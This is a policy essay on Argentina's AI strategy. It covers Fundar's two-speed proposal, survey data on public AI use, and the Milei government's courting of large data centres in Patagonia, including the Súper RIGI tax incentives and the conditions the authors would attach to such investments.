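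The experts rated scenarios from 1 to 5. Investment in research and innovation scored 4.77 for desirability and 4.47 for probability, which is surprisingly high given the cuts. They may have been rating the benefits of investment more than its likelihood, because the study describes the scenario in terms of what sustained investment could do for Argentina. A national strategy scored 4.57 for desirability but only 2.40 for probability. Because so few experts responded, and nearly nine in ten of those invited did not, the results are best read as the opinions of an interested group.

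### Two speeds

Because AI changes quickly and public debate is slow, the authors propose an "estrategia bimodal", or two-speed strategy. The state would act at once to get companies and public offices using AI, while the debate on regulation, bias, privacy and access to data continued. They add that programmes should stay within what the state can carry out and pay for, a sensible lesson from the 2019 plan.

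The Inter-American Development Bank (BID), which lent Argentina the money for AI, has proposed a similar order. Its *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* puts faster adoption in public administration first and leaves research policies to a technical annex. Under Fundar's proposal, research would not wait in this way, and the slow part would be the debate over rules.

The weak point is that rapid adoption may decide the outcome before that debate ends. Fifty hospitals might buy the diagnosis software this year under contracts that let the supplier keep the notes. If Congress forbids this three years later, the notes will already have left the hospitals, the staff will depend on the software, and both the supplier and the hospitals will have reasons to resist the new rule. The debate might also never end, since members of Congress introduced more than 25 AI bills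 in 2024 and passed none of them.

The proposal's comparison of national strategies offers a partial solution. Brazil's strategy includes requirements for fairness, accountability and transparency in public tenders for algorithms, and Chile's adds ethical criteria to state purchasing. An Argentine ministry could put such conditions in its contracts while Congress debates a general law. The conditions would cover the state's own adoption of AI but would not bind private companies.

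### How far adoption has already gone

Many Argentines already use AI without waiting for a national strategy. *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, 2025), which Yankelevich co-wrote, surveyed 1,589 adults for Di Tella University and Fundar in August and September 2025. It found that 45.5 per cent used generative AI for personal purposes and that 27.5 per cent of those in work used it for their jobs. The survey ran online, so it provides little information about people without an internet connection.

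AI use has probably grown since. Costa (2026), in *Según Oxford, la Argentina lidera el boom del uso de la inteligencia*, reports Reuters Institute figures showing that weekly use rose from 21 to 68 per cent in two years. The two surveys measure different things, but both suggest that the public needs little encouragement to try AI.

Most of this use is shallow. About seven in ten users look up information, both at home and at work. Only 6.8 per cent of personal users had taken any course, and 13.7 per cent of those who used AI at work had received training there. Just 16 per cent of workplace users said their organisation had an official AI strategy. A year later, few companies were formally adopting AI and investment was below the regional average, according to a University of San Andrés study reported by Dergarabedian (2026) in *La baja inversión y la escasa adopción frenan la IA en Argentina*.

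These results support part of the two-speed strategy and suggest a change to the rest. Immediate action makes most sense for training and for companies, where adoption lags. Among respondents, 49.3 per cent named lack of knowledge or doubts about AI's usefulness as an obstacle to using it, compared with 17.5 per cent who named cost or access.

The public also wants regulation, which the two-speed strategy leaves for later. In the Di Tella–Fundar survey, 61 per cent favoured regulating AI in Argentina and 18.7 per cent opposed it. When asked what the state should do, with more than one answer allowed, 45.6 per cent chose rules to protect rights. Fewer chose funding national research (19.3 per cent) or promoting AI in the public sector (15.1 per cent), both of which are in Fundar's plans.

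### Risks, and what Yankelevich says on his own

The 2025 article lists bias, loss of privacy, misuse of data and the environmental impact of data centres as risks. It does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer restrain advanced AI systems. Work on industrial policy commonly omitted this risk, but the omission matters more if the state is to promote rapid adoption of systems that act with little supervision.

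Argentines now debate this risk in the press. The technology writer Santiago Bilinkis warned that people could not expect to set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves (Hadad, 2026, *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*). Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, sees no evidence of a danger to humanity (Menghini, 2026, *No hay evidencia*).

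Yankelevich gave his own views on AI surpassing human intelligence in El Cronista's *Empresas y expertos ya analizan un escenario donde la IA supere*, an article apparently from 2025. He said he was both sceptical and excited about the idea. He doubted that anyone could identify a single moment when it happened, because people cannot agree on what it means to know or to reason. He thought conscious machines were far off, but that AI that makes its own decisions and drives its own development was closer, since some programs already wrote other programs and pursued goals.

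This goes well beyond the co-authored article, which treats AI as a technology for Argentina to adopt and develop and hardly discusses who controls it. However, Yankelevich proposed no safeguards in the interview. He was more concerned with AI's effects on jobs, production, education and social organisation. He called these effects enormous already and wanted people to study and address them long before any such turning point. His concern about jobs is a useful addition, because the 2025 article mentions employment as something Argentina could gain by upgrading but has little on the work that AI might replace.

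## Data centres and the Milei government, 2024 to 2026

The Milei government has built its AI policy around data centres. Yankelevich and his co-authors count these among the least valuable parts of the AI value chain. They do not oppose data centres, but argue that they benefit the country only if the state attaches conditions. Since they finished their article in January 2025, investors have proposed several large projects in Patagonia, and the government has backed a bill with large tax breaks for such projects.

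### The government's case

In mid-2024 Demian Reidel, who headed Milei's council of economic advisers, told the Financial Times that Argentina could perhaps become the world's fourth AI hub. In the interview, which El Cronista carried in Spanish, Reidel presented the country to technology companies as a hedge against regulation elsewhere. Reidel said that European rules had put an end to AI there and that the United States might follow, whereas Argentina had an educated population, plenty of land for data centres and a president who believed in low regulation.

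Reidel later told a conference of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence that data centres need a great deal of energy, that few places can supply it, and that the future of AI is nuclear. El Cronista also noted that the government's meetings with OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta in California had produced no agreement on financing. In December 2024 Milei announced a nuclear plan to power AI training centres, but published no details at the time.

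The promise of light regulation is harder to interpret, because Argentina had no AI regulation to remove. Luvini and colleagues conclude that the government meant it would not introduce any. They were also unimpressed by its first AI Week, in December 2024, where multinational companies were prominent and public research institutions were largely absent. The most concrete measure it produced was a prize of 5,000 dollars and some hours on the supercomputer Clementina.

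Argentina's foreign ministry set out the case most fully in January 2026. Gas production in 2024 was the highest since 2006, largely because of the Vaca Muerta shale field. Patagonia has some of the world's best wind for generating power, and its cold air reduces the cost of cooling servers. The region also has few towns to obstruct construction and is close to high-voltage lines and fibre-optic cables. INVAP, an Argentine company that exports research reactors, has designed a 300-megawatt (MW) reactor that could supply data centres.

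The ministry makes a good case on energy. Its case on people relies heavily on universities and CONICET, whose budgets the same government has cut. It also cites the 266,935 works in CONICET's repository as proof of a strong research tradition, but by its own figures only 1,604 of them, or 0.6 per cent, concern computer science. Exports of knowledge-based services, such as software and professional services, are better evidence. They reached 8.9 billion dollars in 2024, and the companies behind them do not need a data centre in Patagonia to keep exporting.

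### What a local data centre adds

Yankelevich and his co-authors argue that a new data centre in Argentina does not directly give local users more compute or make them more productive, because Argentine companies and research groups rent compute over the internet and pay the same whether the servers are in Neuquén or Virginia. A data centre can still bring taxes, jobs, training and orders for local industry, but these depend on what the state negotiates with the investor.

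They name four things the state should settle:

- a tax scheme that brings in revenue, which in their view means taxing the property and the computing equipment
- whether the electricity system can generate and deliver the extra power
- specific environmental rules, above all on water use and energy efficiency
- agreements under which investors train people in Argentina and buy the components that local companies can make

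Other countries make similar demands. Chile, Malaysia and Singapore try to attract data centres while seeking commitments from investors on training and local research. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have at times halted new centres to protect their electricity supply. In some places, the centres' use of water for cooling has caused conflict with residents.

The authors compare AI with nuclear energy, where Argentina has uranium and also designs reactors. They argue that in AI, too, the country should supply more than a cold climate, water and low regulation.

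Their claim that data centres add little value needs some qualification. The foreign ministry cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 73 per cent of the generative AI market in 2024, and all three run enormous data centres, so compute can evidently be very profitable. But these companies also own the software and have the customers. A country that provides only the land and electricity gets only what it charges for them. The objection is really to being limited to that role, and a host country can negotiate better terms.

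The authors call small modular nuclear reactors, which companies would build largely in factories, a promising way to power data centres, because Argentina has the engineers and the technology is clean. They add that the reactors are not a short-term solution, and they give no costs. The dates support their caution, since OpenAI's proposed project would need its first 100 MW by late 2027 and INVAP's reactor is still a design. At least one of the other projects would use gas from Vaca Muerta.

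### Does location matter?

For most research, the distance to the servers does not matter. A team in Córdoba that fine-tunes a model overnight will not notice where the servers are. Even for a chatbot, the delay is small. A signal takes a little under a tenth of a second to travel through fibre from Buenos Aires to Virginia and back, while the answer may take several seconds. The delay would matter for controlling a robot, but in that case a modest data centre in Buenos Aires would be more useful to most Argentines than a huge one in Patagonia.

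Location matters more for law and politics. Argentina's data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so a hospital may prefer a server in Argentina. Foreign suppliers can also raise prices, withdraw a service or obey a foreign government's order to cut off a customer. If hospitals, courts and tax offices all depended on the same few companies, such an order could do serious damage. These are the arguments for "sovereign" AI, which Yankelevich and his co-authors mention only in relation to foundation models, not compute.

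However, the argument does not support the kind of data centre the government is trying to attract. According to the foreign ministry, OpenAI would buy the compute that its proposed Argentine centre produced. The servers would be in Argentina, but Argentine hospitals would have no right to use them. A smaller centre under Argentine control would do more for sovereignty, although both would need imported chips.

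The state could also negotiate a share of the computing power. One per cent of the first 100 MW would be 1 MW, enough to run roughly 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six weeks, compared with sixteen years for the centre in the 2019 plan. Such a clause in the contract would be far more useful to Argentine researchers than having the building nearby. It would also fit well with the paper's proposals, although it is not one of them.

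### The projects

On 10 October 2025 the government announced that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, an Argentine company. Sur Energy would form a joint venture with a cloud infrastructure developer to build a data centre of up to 500 MW in Patagonia, at a cost of up to 25 billion dollars. That maximum is about six times the total data centre investment that Chile expected by 2028.

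The foreign ministry writes that OpenAI commits to buying the compute, but OpenAI's statement was more guarded, saying that the company "welcomes the potential opportunity", as quoted in Corporate Knights' *OpenAI selects Argentina for its first data centre in Latin America*. The article also calls Sur Energy little known. A letter of intent usually leaves the parties free to withdraw, so the project should not count as an investment yet.

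Other companies have since made proposals. The sizes and costs in the table come from The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*, and the last column is their ratio.

| Developer | Place | Size | Announced cost | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sur Energy, with OpenAI | Patagonia | up to 500 MW | about $25 billion | $50 million |
| Pampa Energía | Neuquén | 500 MW | about $900 million, infrastructure only | $1.8 million |
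| FlexDomes, first stage | Neuquén | 120 MW | $1.4 billion | $11.7 million |
| Green Capital | Chubut | 300 MW | $3 billion | $10 million |

Pampa Energía also proposes a smaller centre at Bahía Blanca, with a first stage of 30 MW.

The announced costs per megawatt differ by a factor of almost thirty, so the figures cannot all cover the same things. The OpenAI figure presumably includes the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, while Pampa's covers little more than the site and its power supply. Their sum would not be a meaningful total for Argentine AI investment.

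In September 2026 a Reuters report, published by InfoMoney as *Frio e terras baratas* (2026), described the Argentine projects as being at an early stage. Pampa was still looking for investors. That month Milei also met executives from DayOne Data, an AI infrastructure company, according to Perfil's *Milei recibió a directivos de Tesla y DayOne Data* (2026). Lanzi's *Un grupo de empresas se alió para crear la Cámara Argentina* (2026) reported that nine companies began the paperwork to form an Argentine data centre chamber in October. There is more activity than in January 2025, when Fundar knew of no projects, but it consists mainly of proposals and meetings.

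### The incentives

Large projects can already apply to the RIGI, an incentive regime for large investments that Congress passed in 2024. It offers tax, customs and currency benefits, with minimum investments starting at 200 million dollars. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said on 2 December 2026 that the government had approved 32 projects worth 132 billion dollars and that companies had spent 9.1 billion, about 7 per cent of the total. *De Vaca muerta a los data centers* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports these figures from a business event for oil, gas and energy suppliers.

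The government wants a more generous version of the RIGI, the "Súper RIGI", for industries that are new to the country, including AI, data centres, semiconductors and biotechnology. Under the bill, according to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026), a company investing at least 1 billion dollars would pay 15 per cent income tax and have stable rules for about thirty years. It could write off 60 per cent of the investment in the first year and 20 per cent in each of the next two.

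The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill, but in early September it stalled in the Senate, where the government had not collected enough signatures to get it out of committee. The government accepted amendments to win over its allies, so the bill must go back to the deputies (Lucero Torres, 2026, *El oficialismo acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para obtener el dictamen*). At the start of December it was on the agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions, which run until the end of the month.

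### How far the government has met the four conditions

The government's tax policy has moved away from what Yankelevich and his co-authors recommend. Suppose the bill passes and a company spends 1.4 billion dollars on a data centre that earns 200 million a year before depreciation. The company could deduct the whole 1.4 billion within three years and carry losses forward without a time limit, so it would pay no income tax for seven years, and then 30 million a year. By then it would probably have replaced many of its chips and be deducting the cost of the new ones. The 200 million figure is invented, but the delay would be long under any realistic assumption. Property tax could still bring in money, though in Argentina it belongs to the provinces.

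The government has partly addressed data centres' demand for electricity. If the five centres proposed by the four developers ran at full power all year, they would use about 12.7 terawatt-hours, roughly 9 per cent of Argentina's current consumption. Provincial governors asked that large data centres generate their own power so that they would not compete with households, according to M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026). M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) reports that by 3 September the government had accepted a weaker amendment, which requires large data centres to have their own substations. A substation connects a site to the grid and changes the voltage, but does not generate electricity.

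TechRepublic's *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* reports that the region needs major upgrades to its power lines and fibre before the planned centres can operate. Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech eyes glacier-strewn Patagonia for building mega AI data centers* also reports that fibre lines are scarce there. The foreign ministry, however, lists nearby power lines and fibre among Patagonia's advantages. Both can be true, because a power line may run near a site but lack the capacity for another 500 MW.

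Water use and efficiency remain unsettled. The amendments reported in September dealt with electricity and suppliers, and the environmental effects of the OpenAI project were unclear when the government announced it. Patagonia's cold air should reduce the need for water, but how much depends on the cooling system. A limit on water use would therefore put little burden on a well-designed project.

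The government has gone furthest on local suppliers. The amended bill would require a minimum share of local purchases, which M24Digital puts at 20 per cent. The government's allies and the Argentine Industrial Union want only goods made in Argentina to count. If purchases from any local company counted, an investor could meet the requirement by ordering foreign servers through an importer in Buenos Aires, without buying things like transformers, cables or cooling equipment from Argentine factories. The reported amendments did not include training, the other half of this condition.

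The government has not fully met any of the four, and the partial progress depends on a bill that Congress has not passed.

### Must investment come first?

The government's best reply is that Argentina has to attract investment before it can attach conditions to it. When Reidel gave the 2024 interview, annual inflation was 289 per cent, capital controls were strict, and other Latin American countries were competing for the same companies. A risky country has to offer investors better terms than a safe one, and a long list of demands might leave Argentina with no data centres to tax.

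This is a serious argument for offering generous terms, but it does not justify leaving the conditions until later. The Súper RIGI would guarantee its terms for about thirty years, so a company that entered in 2027 could hold the state to them until about 2057. If the state wants a share of the compute or a training programme, it has to ask before it signs. Investors value the guarantee, so the government can offer it in exchange for these conditions.

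Investors may have bigger worries than conditions of this sort. Ignacio Labaqui, an analyst at the consultancy Medley Global Advisors, said in 2024 that technology companies would first want lasting economic reforms and an end to capital controls. A requirement to train some technicians is a minor cost compared with the risk of being unable to take profits out of the country.

The government seems to be changing its mind about buying locally. Rodríguez reports that by December 2026 it was taking a firmer line. Caputo told large companies to look after their suppliers and promised monthly events to bring them together. Earlier in the year, the Vicuña mining project had chosen Chinese suppliers for its largest modular camp, but it later hired two Argentine companies to assemble three more structures.

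Caputo also said that 82 per cent of the money spent under the RIGI had gone on local purchases, well above the proposed minimum. But Argentina has long-established suppliers to the oil, gas and mining industries, and it does not make AI chips. A data centre would probably buy much less locally, so the minimum matters more for data centres.

### The rest of the government's AI policy

The policy extends beyond data centres. The foreign ministry lists a programme from 2024 to promote AI in the justice system, for administrative work and court proceedings, and PAIDEIA, which brings AI tools into education at all levels. It also lists a 2024 decision by the Milei government on the interministerial table on AI, which it had inherited. This slightly weakens the claim in the Fundar paper that Milei's government built on nothing its predecessors had done.

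In 2025 the ministry cited the 2019 plan abroad as evidence that Argentina had been preparing an institutional framework for AI, without mentioning that the plan never took effect.

The AI bills introduced in Congress in 2024 had no common approach, according to Luvini and colleagues, who draw on a review by Guilera and others. Many proposed a general AI law, while others would have amended the laws on personal data, intellectual property or consumer protection, or the penal code's sections on digital crime. The government's plan for light regulation therefore faced little organised opposition, but companies had no assurance that a later Congress would keep regulation light. Reidel had wanted a law friendly to innovation, which would have given companies some assurance.

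A successful data centre programme would also have a limited effect on Argentina's position in the region. The Latin American AI index, which ranked the country sixth in 2025, covers three areas: enabling factors such as infrastructure; research, development and adoption; and governance. New data centres would mainly help with enabling factors.
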